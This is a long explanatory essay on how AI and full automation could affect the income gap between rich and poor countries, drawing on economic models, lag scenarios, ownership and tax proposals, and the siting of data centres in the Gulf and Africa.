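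AI is also spreading faster than many forecasters assumed. ChatGPT spread much faster than the internet did, but Filippucci and colleagues assume that firms will adopt AI at the speed of earlier digital technologies. One American study in the World Bank's report estimates that AI made output per worker in 2026 2.2% higher than forecasters had expected in January 2020. Acemoglu's estimate for a whole decade was 0.7%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because output per worker also rises when firms buy more equipment, which Acemoglu's figure leaves out. It is also hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened after 2020, and the IMF still sees only modest effects in data for whole economies. But a forecast as low as Acemoglu's now looks less plausible than it did in 2024.

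If AI's effects are much larger than forecast, the gap between countries would widen much more. Suppose AI raised American output by 50% over a decade and a poor country's by 25%, the same two-to-one ratio that Cerutti and colleagues found. An income ratio of 25 to 1 between the two countries would become 30 to 1.

The two-to-one pattern might not hold, however. The World Bank considers moderate progress most likely, with a quarter of jobs in developing countries exposed to AI by 2035. In another of its scenarios, AI learns routine manual work and the share rises above 50%. Farm and factory workers in poor countries could then produce much more, but AI would also threaten many more of their jobs.

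The forecasts in the table don't show which of these effects would be larger. Filippucci and colleagues leave out the possibility that AI will match people at all cognitive work. Cerutti and colleagues' model has no unemployment and no foreign ownership of firms, so it can't show how many workers would lose their jobs or how much profit would go abroad.

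## What happens to the gap if machines do most of the work?

The IMF's and World Bank's forecasts assume that AI takes over a limited share of tasks. They do not cover full automation, a hypothetical state in which machines can do all work as well as people, at lower cost. Economists study full automation, and the steps towards it, with much simpler models that have two countries and a few equations. In most of these models, poor countries become richer but stop catching up with rich ones, or fall further behind for decades.

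### Robots that replace workers

In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) modeled the world as a rich region and a poor one. In their model, a "robot" is any machine or software that can substitute for a worker. The two regions can buy the same robots and differ only in total factor productivity, which they set so that income per head is 15 times as high in the rich region, roughly the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. AI progress then doubles the productivity of robots in both regions.

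The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap workers for robots. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of robots, firms use about σ% more robots per worker. It follows that

robots per worker in the rich region ÷ robots per worker in the poor region = (rich wage ÷ poor wage)^σ

If wages are ten times as high in the rich region, firms there use ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, but 1,000 times as many when σ is 3. Alonso and colleagues assumed that robots initially earn 4% of income in the rich region. When σ is 3, the share in the poor region is about 0.02% in their model, so making robots twice as good helps that region very little.

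| σ | Long-run gain, rich region | Long-run gain, poor region | Income ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 15 to 1 |
| 2 | 15% | 1% | 17 to 1 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.15% | 21 to 1 |

The 39% is the economists' own figure, and the other gains follow from their long-run equations.

The poor region can do worse than this during the transition. Robots, and the factories and equipment they work with, become so profitable in the rich region that savers in the poor region lend their money there. When σ is 3, the poor region's capital stock shrinks for a long time and its output falls below the starting level. Its wages fall further than wages in the rich region and take longer to recover. Eventually the interest on those loans lets the poor region consume more than it produces. If its government blocks the outflow of capital, output hardly falls, but the region loses almost all of the long-run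 gain in consumption.

Alonso and colleagues then let robots replace only unskilled workers, who make up 98% of the workforce in the poor region and 70% in the rich one. This cuts the rich region's gain from 39% to 23%, because skilled workers become a bottleneck. When they also let the regions trade two goods, the poor region makes only the one that needs more unskilled labour. Better robots lower the price of that good, which worsens the poor region's terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports). If σ is high enough, the poor region's output falls permanently.

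The permanent fall depends on which workers the robots are assumed to replace. Alonso and colleagues note that the price effect would reverse if robots replaced skilled workers. A σ of 3 is also at the top of their range. Across 43 countries in 2010, those with 10% higher manufacturing wages had about 17% more robots per worker, which suggests a σ of about 1.65. That estimate is based on a correlation in data on industrial robots, and AI now does more office work than physical work.

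### AI that replaces skilled workers

The Heckscher-Ohlin model, the textbook account of trade between rich and poor countries, can be used to predict what happens if AI replaces people whose jobs need long schooling. In this model, countries export goods that rely heavily on whatever they have plenty of, so Bangladesh sells clothing and Taiwan sells chips. In its simplest version, trade equalises pay for the same type of work everywhere, so rich countries are richer only because a larger share of their workers are skilled.

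Suppose the world has 100 workers, 20 in the North and 80 in the South. Ten workers in each region are skilled, and a skilled worker earns twice as much as an unskilled one. Average income in the North is then 1.33 times that in the South. Skilled workers receive a third of the world's income, and the South as a whole receives 75%.

Suppose AI can do all skilled work in unlimited amounts. Accounts, designs and legal advice become plentiful and cheap, and people spend more on work that AI can't do. Skilled workers' pay falls until they are better off in other jobs. In the end everyone earns the same wage, so the wage gap between North and South disappears.

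The gap in total income may not disappear, because the third of world income that used to pay skilled workers now goes to the owners of AI as AI rents, meaning income above what competition would leave them. Of every $100 of world income, $67 goes to wages, and the South receives $53 of that because it has 80% of the workers. To keep its original $75, it needs another $22 of the $33 in rents, or about two-thirds.

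| Share of AI rents the South owns | Average income, North ÷ South |
|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.3 |
| 5% | 3.3 |
| 65% | 1.3 |
| 80% | 1.0 |

The South needs such a large share because most people live there. The threshold depends on the invented numbers. If skilled workers had initially earned four times the unskilled wage, the South would need 58% of the rents. Even with 5% of the rents, its people would be better off than before once world output had grown by about 36%.

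The model's biggest weakness is that schooling accounts for all income differences in it, so the gap between North and South in the example is far smaller than the real one. When Alonso and colleagues allowed for differences in skill, they still had to assume that the rich region was about 2.6 times as productive to match the real income gap. AI that helps skilled workers without replacing them would raise their pay, so wages would diverge too. And if AI companies compete hard, much of the $33 would go to their customers through lower prices.

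### Why full automation would end catch-up growth

Both models leave some work for people. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, model what happens as machines take over more of it. In their model, a poor country sells goods made with cheap labour. Automation raises world output but cuts the share that goes to labour. Unless the world already has a great deal of capital per worker, the second effect is larger and the country becomes poorer in absolute terms.

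More investment can eventually reverse this loss, because investors keep adding machines until the return falls back to its old level, and workers with more machines earn more. But if land or minerals are scarce, their owners may take the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz concluded that convergence might be "arrested, perhaps even reversed".

Trammell, an economist, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider full automation in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They credit Korinek and Stiglitz with the point that catch-up growth would then lose its main source. If machines can produce goods without workers, a poor country's spare workers are no longer an advantage.

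Returns fall in the Solow model because there are only so many people to run the machines. Under full automation, a workshop's tenth machine adds as much as its first, so output is proportional to capital:

Y = q × K

Here q is the yearly output of one unit of capital. Suppose a country invests a share s of its output and a share δ of its capital wears out each year. Capital then grows each year by s × q × K − δ × K. Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

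growth = s × q − δ

This is the formula in *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença 2026), a technical note that accompanies the Coefficient Giving essay on catch-up growth. It no longer includes the amount of capital, so a country with little capital grows no faster than one with a lot. If two countries have the same s, q and δ and constant populations, they grow at the same rate, and the ratio of their incomes stays equal to the initial ratio of their capital.

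The economists Korinek and Suh used a q of 0.5, a δ of 10% and a long-run investment share of 56%, which gives growth of 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 18% a year. In a hypothetical example, Arden has an income of $40,000 a head and Belmar has $4,000, and Arden also has ten times as much capital per head.

| After 20 years | Arden | Belmar | Relative gap | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth (2% and 5%) | $59,400 | $10,600 | 5.6 to 1 | $48,800 |
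| Full automation (18% in both) | $1,096,000 | $110,000 | 10 to 1 | $986,000 |

People in Belmar would be about ten times as rich under full automation as under ordinary growth, but the relative gap would not narrow. Someone who cares mainly about poverty and someone who cares mainly about inequality could reasonably prefer different rows of this table.

Assuming that both countries save at the same rate is generous to Belmar. If Belmar invested 60% of its output and Arden 56%, Belmar would grow at 20% and the income ratio would halve in about 41 years. But Trammell and Patel expect the reverse, because richer people tend to save more and earn higher returns. Many of the fastest-growing firms are private and open only to large investors, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If Arden's investors owned a robot factory in Belmar, its profits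 would also count as Arden's income.

Countries with the right natural resources might still catch up. Trammell and Patel put the natural-resource share of world income at about 5%, so the poorest countries could earn at most about that much from resources, even if they owned all of them. For the least developed countries, which produce about 1.4% of world output, 5% would be a large gain. But they own only part of the world's resources, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources, for example.

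The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* describes a political risk. If machines do the mining, a government needs little from its citizens except the legal authority to sell the minerals. Whoever controls the government can keep the money, which gives rivals a strong reason to seize power.

### Would human work stay essential?

Trammell and Patel's result holds only if labour stops being a bottleneck altogether. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht replies that labour's share of income could fall a long way without reaching zero. It would reach zero only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in everything or capital grew without limit.

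Growth can continue without limit only if the return on capital stays high enough however much capital accumulates. It has to exceed depreciation plus the 3% to 5% a year that savers want for postponing spending. Fast progress raises depreciation because new machines make old ones obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, each unit of capital has to produce at least 33% of its value every year, indefinitely.

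That condition is demanding, but Korinek and Suh's model meets it because capital produces 50% of its value each year. If depreciation rises from 10% to 30%, growth in the model falls from 18% a year to about 8%. Obsolescence would slow growth without restoring the advantage of having little capital. If capital also produced only 30% of its value each year, it would stop growing, and Albrecht's case of a high but finite capital share would be more likely.

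Partial automation would slow catch-up growth without ending it. Suppose machines do a share f of all tasks, so that output per worker is proportional to capital per worker raised to the power f. In the Solow model, the gap between two otherwise identical countries, measured in logarithms, then closes each year by

(1 − f) × (growth in output per worker + population growth + depreciation)

If the three rates in the second bracket add up to 8%, the gap closes by 4.8% a year when f is 0.4 and by 1.6% when f is 0.8. Countries have caught up more slowly than either rate because they differ in much more than capital. But under this formula, catch-up would slow long before all jobs disappeared.

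Some economists expect this stage to last a very long time. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that in the United States, machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Growth has come largely from moving tasks from people to machines. But production also depends on "weak links", essential tasks that machines can't yet do well, and these limit total output. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* reports their forecast that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

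Trammell and Patel answer that automation doesn't have to reach every job. People may always want human singers or priests, but the argument holds if buyers accept a machine-made alternative and don't shift most of their spending to the human version as machine-made goods become cheap. They also argue that the reward for replacing the remaining workers rises as long as wages do. This is a strong argument about the eventual outcome, but it doesn't establish when that outcome would arrive. The timing matters because a poor country that had another 30 years of ordinary catch-up growth would enter full automation with more capital and a smaller gap.

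### A ten-year delay

Full automation would not arrive everywhere at once. Coefficient Giving uses the term "detachment window" for the years after AI speeds up growth in rich countries, when poor ones have not yet received the same boost. Its model assumes that every country automates along the same path, but that poor countries do so D years later:

D = h × log₂(cost disadvantage)

The cost of machines halves every h years. The cost disadvantage compares how expensive machines are relative to labour in the two countries. Suppose it costs twice as much to install and run a machine in a poor country, because loans, power and engineers cost more, and labour there costs a fifth as much per unit of output. The disadvantage is then 2 × 5 = 10, and machine costs must halve about 3.3 times to offset it. If they halve every three years, the time this takes, D, is 3 × 3.3, or about ten years.

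Growth in rich countries rises from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years, and poor countries get the same 16-point boost ten years later. The gap that the delay creates keeps widening for 25 years, until poor countries have received the full boost, and then stays at

e^(boost × lag) = e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 4.95

The 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries other than China have an average income of $4,200. By the equations in Latham-Proença's note, that average would reach about $108,000 after 25 years if their countries automated at the same time as rich countries, and about $22,000 with the delay. The second figure is a fifth of the first, though still five times today's income. Rich countries' incomes would grow about 23-fold over the same years, so with the delay the income ratio between rich and poor countries would be about 4.4 times as high as it is now.

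The fivefold figure depends on both the lag and the amount of automation. The table shows how many times richer poor countries would be without the lag.

| Share of human tasks that machines eventually take over | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 24.5 |

None of these inputs is well measured. The 18% comes from Korinek and Suh's scenario, and Latham-Proença uses it as a benchmark without claiming it is a forecast. The ten-year lag is a judgement based on earlier technologies. The internet reached poor countries about six years after rich ones, and computers and mobile phones took six to eight years, but smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

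The model also treats the whole delay as lost income, although part of it reflects a sensible choice. In the example, three of the ten years come from expensive machines and seven from cheap labour. Better power supplies and cheaper loans could remove the three years, but the other seven would shrink only as labour became more expensive.

Coefficient Giving describes four possible sequels.

| Sequel | Growth after the window | What happens to the fivefold gap |
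|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Stays high everywhere | It becomes permanent |
| Fade | Slows in rich countries first | It closes as poor countries get the rest of the boost |
| Singularity | Keeps accelerating | It explodes, unless abundance makes income differences irrelevant |
| Convergence | Faster in poor countries than in rich ones | It closes while growth stays high |

The model leads to the plateau because it contains nothing that would close the gap. The derivation for full automation also leads there, with all countries ending up growing at the same rate. Even in the fade, billions of people would spend decades on much lower incomes than they could have had. Coefficient Giving values each year cut from poor countries' lag at $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of the world's yearly output.

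The commenter Rasmus Andersen thinks the fixed lag is too optimistic. Many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies, and electricity still hasn't reached everyone. If poor countries stop partway along the path, the gap keeps growing after year 25.

### Could poor countries copy ideas and get cheap advice?

In the convergence scenario, growth has to come from things that poor countries can copy for free. A factory in Malawi can't use a machine that is running in Ohio, but it can use the same chemical formula as a factory there. If AI mostly produced better medicines, seeds and designs, a country with little capital could benefit almost at once, and the lag would matter less.

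Coefficient Giving replies that most of the gains during the transition are built into expensive machines. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that the ideas themselves will be free. Governments in rich countries paid for much of the research behind earlier technologies, and anyone could read it, but private companies now hold much of the knowledge about AI and can keep their algorithms and data secret. They suggest letting developing countries use patented inventions for free while the patents run in rich countries. Inventors would lose little, because they earn most of their profit in rich markets.

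AI may also supply expertise that poor countries lack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His dream scenario was growth of 20% a year in developing countries, half of it from AI-assisted economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He was less sure of this than of AI's scientific benefits. If rich countries grew by 10% a year, the ratio of their incomes to those of developing countries would halve in about eight years. If they grew by 18%, halving it would take about 41 years, so even 20% growth in developing countries would narrow the gap quickly only if rich countries grew much more slowly.

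The lag formula can help estimate how much expertise would narrow the gap. In the example, machines cost twice as much to install and run in the poor country. If AI advisers removed that disadvantage completely, for instance by doing the work of missing engineers, the lag would fall from ten years to seven. The final gap would narrow substantially, from about 5 to 3.1, but would remain large.

The advice might not help those who need it most. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) distinguish between AI that lowers the cost of adopting technology for everyone and AI that mainly helps people and firms that are already capable. They are most concerned about economies below a threshold of human capital, meaning the skills that let people learn and adapt new methods. They recommend using AI to cut the costs of learning and installing technology there, since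 access alone may do little. The Kenyan trial of an AI business mentor, which helped only the stronger businesses, fits the pattern they worry about.

### Who would own the machines?

A poor country that builds no AI can still own part of the industry by buying shares. If the governments of the least developed countries put $100 per person into a fund, it would cost about $120 billion, nearly three times the foreign investment those countries received in 2025. If AI shares earned 18% a year, each $100 would grow to about $2,700 after 20 years, compared with $265 at an ordinary 5%. The fund would work like insurance, because it would pay most when the country's workers lost most.

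The fund would be a poor way to get rich, because share prices already include the profits that investors expect. It would earn unusual returns only if AI turned out to be more profitable than forecast. Small funds may also be shut out of the best investments. Trammell and Patel note that the sultan of Oman can invest in a private AI company such as xAI, while an American with an ordinary pension account can't do so directly. A government that buys foreign shares also has less to spend on schools and power lines, which would raise its people's incomes even if AI disappointed.

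Private savers face a similar choice. In Alonso and colleagues' model, lending to the rich region lowers output in the poor region, but it is also the only way the poor region's people share in the returns on robots. A country could therefore produce less and still consume more. In practice, mostly the rich have money to invest abroad, so inequality inside the country would probably rise.

Hosting data centres is a weak substitute for owning them. A foreign owner pays for land and electricity and pays some tax, but these payments hardly rise if AI becomes more valuable. A host government with cheap electricity to offer could ask for shares as part of the price, but few low-income countries have enough spare electricity to bargain this way.

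Korinek and Stiglitz propose that firms give shares to a public fund, owned by all citizens, if they receive government help or build on publicly funded research. This could spread AI profits widely in the countries that paid for the research, but Malawi paid for almost none of it. The plan would help poor countries only if the governments running such funds gave foreigners a share.

### Taxes and transfers between countries

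Within a country, a government can tax the winners from automation and pay the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz note that no institution can do this between countries, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens. Alonso and colleagues also consider large-scale redistribution much less plausible between countries than within them. The Argument finds little precedent for large and lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones, and predicts that voters will resist letting in migrants whose labour is no longer needed.

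The transfers needed to narrow the gap are large because most people live in poor countries. Suppose Belmar has four times Arden's population, and Arden's income per head is 10 times Belmar's. If Arden gave Belmar 1% of its income, income per head in Belmar would rise by 2.5%. Halving the ratio would take about 22% of Arden's income every year.

Growth raises the amount of money those percentages represent. One per cent of Arden's income is worth $100 for each person in Belmar today and would be worth about $2,700 after 20 years of full automation. Transfers that did little for the relative gap could therefore provide many times the money needed to end extreme poverty. Giving might also become easier, since Arden would still be about 27 times as rich as today after the transfer. But foreign aid depends on voters' goodwill, and Belmar would have no more power to insist on it than poor countries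 have now.

Trammell and Patel think a progressive global tax on capital would be almost the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They admit it would be hard to enforce, because capital can move to whichever country taxes it least. They consider redistribution between countries more valuable under full automation than today, but even less realistic. Albrecht objects that even a tax with no loopholes would discourage saving, so people would build fewer machines, and wages would fall as long as machines still need workers.

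Albrecht's objection applies much less to a tax on AI rents. Rents are, by definition, income beyond what owners need to keep investing, so a government can tax part of them without reducing the supply of machines. But it is hard to measure rents and to decide which country may tax them. Multinational companies can now report their profits where tax rates are low. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest dividing each company's worldwide profit among countries by a formula, so that a government could tax a share of an AI company's profit even if the company had no office in its country.

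In the North–South example, AI rents are a third of world income. If the formula allocated profit by sales, and each country bought AI in proportion to its output, a 25% tax would raise about 8% of output for every government. For the least developed countries, that would be several times what they now receive in foreign investment. Rich countries would collect the same 8%, so the tax would do little to narrow the gap on its own, but poor countries would no longer depend on other governments' generosity for a share of the profits. A formula that allocated profit by population would give them far more, but rich countries would be much less likely to agree to it.

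## Would automated production move to poor countries?

Even if people in rich countries owned nearly all the machines, some of those machines might run in poor countries and bring jobs, tax revenue and export earnings. Automation weakens the main attraction of poor countries, low wages, but it also removes some of the problems that have kept factories away from the poorest ones.

### When wages stop mattering

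Suppose a product costs $100 to make in Arden. Workers in Belmar produce as much per hour for a quarter of the wage, but everything else costs 15% more because the power fails, loans are expensive and parts come from abroad. If wages make up $30 of Arden's cost, Belmar spends $7.50 on wages and $80.50 on everything else, so it makes the product for $88. If automation cuts wages to 5% of Arden's cost, Belmar's low wages save very little.

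| Wages as a share of Arden's cost | Belmar's wages | Belmar's other costs | Belmar's total, if Arden's is $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $7.50 | $80.50 | $88.00 |
| 16.7% | $4.20 | $95.80 | $100.00 |
| 5% | $1.25 | $109.25 | $110.50 |

Production is cheaper in Belmar only while wages make up more than a sixth of Arden's costs. Once wages fall to 5% of Arden's costs, Belmar can compete only if its other costs are less than 4% above Arden's.

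In the table, Belmar's factory automates too, but its owner could instead keep the workers and go on making the product for $88. Buyers would stay until automation cut Arden's cost by more than 12%. After that, Belmar would lose the order whichever method it used, unless it also reduced its other costs.

### Could robot factories go anywhere?

Trammell and Patel expect automated capital to be much more mobile than this calculation suggests. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, they argue that once a shortage of skilled workers no longer limits the use of machines, robot factories "can easily go anywhere", including places with few people or little schooling.

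They also expect capital to move faster, because investors can move it by building the next factory somewhere else. If capital earns 5% a year and investors reinvest all the earnings in one of two countries that started with equal capital, that country will have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes less than a year.

If they are right about skills, part of Belmar's 15% disadvantage would disappear along with its low-wage advantage. The Mumbai textile plants lost money through poor management, and the Ethiopian factories kept losing newly trained workers. An automated plant would have neither problem if AI could run it well. But automation would leave other obstacles in place and make some of them worse.

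| Obstacle | Effect of automation |
|---|---|
| Skills, training and turnover | Mostly disappears |
| Management | Mostly disappears, if AI can run the plant |
| Unreliable power | Gets worse, because machines replace people |
| Expensive loans | Gets worse, because more of the cost comes up front |
| War, seizure and weak courts | Fewer workers to keep safe, but more equipment to lose |
| Distance from customers and suppliers | Stays about the same |

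The cost of borrowing could outweigh all the costs that automation removes. If political risk creates a 5% chance each year of losing a plant, an investor who wants an 8% annual return has to earn 13.7% in the years the plant survives. This raises the yearly cost of a machine that lasts ten years by about 27%. If machines make up 60% of an automated product's cost, political risk alone adds 16% to the total, slightly more than the 15% in the example.

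Firms could protect an automated factory in some of the ways that oil companies protected offshore platforms during Angola's civil war, with its own power supply, a few guards and staff who fly in. But oil companies accepted the danger because the oil was there, while a firm that can build its factory anywhere can choose a safer place.

Trammell and Patel make their argument about mobility in a discussion of taxes. When wages hardly matter, taxes account for more of the difference between locations. Belmar could attract factories by taxing them very little, but it would then give up most of the tax revenue, which would be its main gain from factories that employ few workers.

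### Data centres as a test

A data centre is already much like a fully automated factory. It turns electricity into a product, employs few people and delivers its output by cable, so wages hardly affect where it is built, and distance matters much less than it does for a shirt factory. If automated production can go anywhere, the locations of data centres should be some of the earliest evidence of it.

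In practice, data centres go where power and networks are good. Aykut, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, list reliable electricity, fast international connections, available land, finance, predictable rules and nearby customers among the factors that attract them. Foreign firms announced more than $320 billion of data-centre investment in 2025. The table adds up Aykut and colleagues' figures for announcements from 2016 to September 2025.

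| Destination | Announced foreign investment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | $336 billion | 42% |
| East Asia and Pacific | $244 billion | 31% |
| North America | $98 billion | 12% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | $49 billion | 6% |
| Africa | $33 billion | 4% |
| Middle East | $29 billion | 4% |
| Emerging Europe | $10 billion | 1% |

Some middle-income countries do well at attracting data centres, above all Malaysia, India and Brazil. Vietnam has been very good at attracting factories, but its power shortages in 2023 and its weak transmission lines can put off data-centre investors. Trammell and Patel are therefore right that production with few workers can go to places with no special advantage in labour, but so far it has gone to those with good power grids.

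Firms from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have plenty of capital and experience of building in a hot, dry country. Yet of the $75 billion of data centres they announced abroad, only $2 billion was for Africa, compared with $45 billion for Western Europe and $23 billion for North America.

Data centers are an imperfect test of where automated factories would go. US limits on exports of advanced chips restrict where data centers can be built, but would not affect a robot factory making toys. The type of computing matters too. Training a large model takes a lot of steady power and usually happens at a few very big sites. Answering users' questions (inference) works better close to the users, so poorer countries have a better chance of hosting it.

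### The Gulf and the war with Iran

The Gulf seems to receive less investment than Africa in the table only because the figures leave out domestic investors. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads construction of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The first phase, called Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion, more than foreign firms announced for the whole Middle East in almost ten years. In exchange for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States.

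The campus depends on abundant energy. At full size, it could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Kenya's whole grid peaks at about 2.4 gigawatts, half of what the campus would need.

The war with Iran tested whether investors would accept danger to get that power. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and mapped its supposed location. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

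The UAE is revising the project's design in response to the attacks, six people familiar with the plans told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of them said the government would probably spread the data centres around the country instead of building a single campus. It is also considering air defences, underground sites and putting the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. Two people said the first phase would go ahead with extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

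Investors do not seem to have given up on the region. Combs's *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (2026) reported that speakers at a forum in June said big companies "aren't going to walk away". In September, Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported that Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and still planned to build more than 6 gigawatts.

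One reason is that Americans increasingly object to data centres near their homes. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) cites a survey in which local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Under Development counts more than 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. Saudi Arabia and the UAE hope to attract some of the projects that American towns turn away.

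This is weak evidence that the war made no difference. Many of the people quoted have a stake in the projects, and state-backed companies may keep building for political reasons. New commitments by foreign firms would be stronger evidence. Reuters also could not establish how much the redesign would cost or delay the work. Still, the war seems to have made Gulf sites more expensive without making investors look elsewhere, just as wars rarely drove oil companies away.

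### Africa's grids and cables

Africa has 0.6% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026). Under Development puts South Africa's share of the continent's capacity at about three-quarters. If both figures are right, the rest of Africa, with more than a sixth of the world's people, has about 0.15% of the world's capacity.

South Africa leads even though its coal-fired grid is so unreliable that data-centre operators built their own solar farms. They chose South Africa for Johannesburg's financial sector and good fibre connections, and for the six undersea cables that land at Cape Town. Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt also have good cable connections. Aykut and colleagues report that Nigeria and South Africa have each attracted more than $5 billion of foreign data-centre investment since 2020.

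Most of these sites serve local customers. More than 80% of African data is stored abroad, and Nigeria alone spends an estimated $850 million a year on foreign cloud services. A data centre in Lagos mainly wins banks, telephone companies and government agencies back from foreign providers. This saves foreign currency, but the business is much smaller than an industry that exports worldwide.

In 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced an investment of more than $1 billion in a data centre at Olkaria, Kenya, where underground heat generates electricity. *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (allAfrica, 2026) describes the problems with power and policy that followed. The project was suspended by August 2026, and in September *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called it Microsoft's most stalled project in Africa. A Greek company, Amaco Energy, has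 since proposed a $1.5 billion data centre in Mombasa that would not use the national grid (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*).

G42 was behind both the UAE project, which continued through missile attacks, and the Kenyan project, which stalled even though the country was at peace. The UAE had the electricity and the money, and Kenya did not have enough of either.

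Some automated production can move to a low-income country quickly, as Bitcoin mining did in Ethiopia. Miners, who earn digital currency by running computers, need little except cheap power and can move their machines elsewhere. Ethiopia legalised Bitcoin mining in 2022 and sold miners its surplus hydropower, earning about $220 million in its best year, or less than $2 per Ethiopian. But as the economy grew, Ethiopians needed more electricity themselves, and the grid could not supply both them and the miners. Within three years, the government moved to wind down the miners' contracts.

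Under Development concludes from this that power surpluses in poor countries tend to be temporary because growth uses them up. Losing its power supply would hurt a data centre more than it hurt bitcoin miners, because a data centre takes years to repay its cost.

### What a host country earns

Dario Amodei has said it would be "great to build data centers in Africa" as long as China did not own them. He was answering Patel, who asked him in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* what could replace catch-up growth once labour is no longer scarce, and whether poor countries would have to rely on philanthropy. Amodei said philanthropy should play a part but that growth is better when it comes from within. He also wanted some of the new companies that use AI to develop medicines to start in developing countries, where people would set them up and supervise the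 AI.

The main objection is that the host earns little. Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre costs $3 billion, in line with the price of Stargate UAE, and runs all year. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $44 million a year. If a fifth of the site's value wears out or becomes obsolete each year, the owner loses $600 million annually, nearly 14 times the power bill. Most of the revenue therefore has to go to whoever paid for the equipment, and some of the $44 million goes towards generating the power.

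The same arithmetic explains why cheap power alone does not attract data centres. Each idle hour costs the owner about $68,000 in unused equipment and saves only $5,000 in electricity, so an owner would pay more for reliable power.

The $3 billion site would employ few people. Even with 200 workers, as many as a very large campus has, it would require $15 million of investment per job. Ethiopia's Hawassa Industrial Park cost about $7,000 per job at peak employment, not counting the factories' machines.

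Companies often publish much larger job estimates. Google expected its $2 billion investment in Malaysia to support about 26,500 jobs by 2030. Such estimates usually include construction workers, suppliers and people at firms that use the service. Construction can employ thousands, but only for a few years.

Tax revenue could be more valuable. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, expected nearly $900 million in tax revenue from them in fiscal year 2025, or about $2,000 per resident. A low-income country would struggle to do the same, because it has less to offer than Loudoun and may have to give tax breaks to attract even one site.

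Hosting data centres could still help in other ways. An operator can sign a long contract for solar or wind power, which lets developers borrow the money to build the plant, and may pay for new substations and fibre that others can use. But where the grid is already short of power, a data centre can cause more outages or raise prices for everyone else. The World Bank warns that without skilled people, start-ups and affordable energy, a local data centre may be underused.

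Poor countries can also use AI that runs elsewhere. Indermit Gill of the World Bank said that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026). Amodei's suggestion about medicine companies might do more for growth than his suggestion about data centres, since a successful company earns profits and trains people. But he expects people to have a role in these companies during the transition, and that role would shrink as AI needed less supervision.

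### Cheap energy

If low wages stop attracting factories, cheap energy might do so. Suppose a product costs $100 to make in Arden, including $40 for energy, and Belmar pays half as much for energy but 15% more for everything else. Belmar then spends $20 on energy and $69 on the rest, for a total of $89. By the same reasoning as for wages, Belmar is cheaper as long as energy is more than about 23% of Arden's cost. Energy may exceed that share for iron and aluminium, but it does not for shirts and phones.

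Selling the energy itself has proved difficult. Namibia planned a $10 billion project to turn desert sun and wind into hydrogen products for Europe, but the German utility RWE, its most important prospective customer, withdrew in September 2025 because European demand was growing too slowly. Only about a ninth of the low-emission hydrogen production that companies have announced worldwide for 2030 comes from projects that are financed or built. In Morocco, a company wanted to lay a 4,000-kilometre cable to Britain that could have met 8% of British electricity demand at about half the price of power from Britain's new nuclear plant, but the British government refused to back it because it preferred domestic power.

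Energy-intensive products are easier to export than energy itself. In April 2025, the company HyIron began producing iron at Oshivela in the Namibian desert, using clean power instead of the coal most ironmakers use. *Under Development* describes such production as the most promising way to use cheap energy, but notes that the plant employs only dozens of people, while clothing factories employed thousands.

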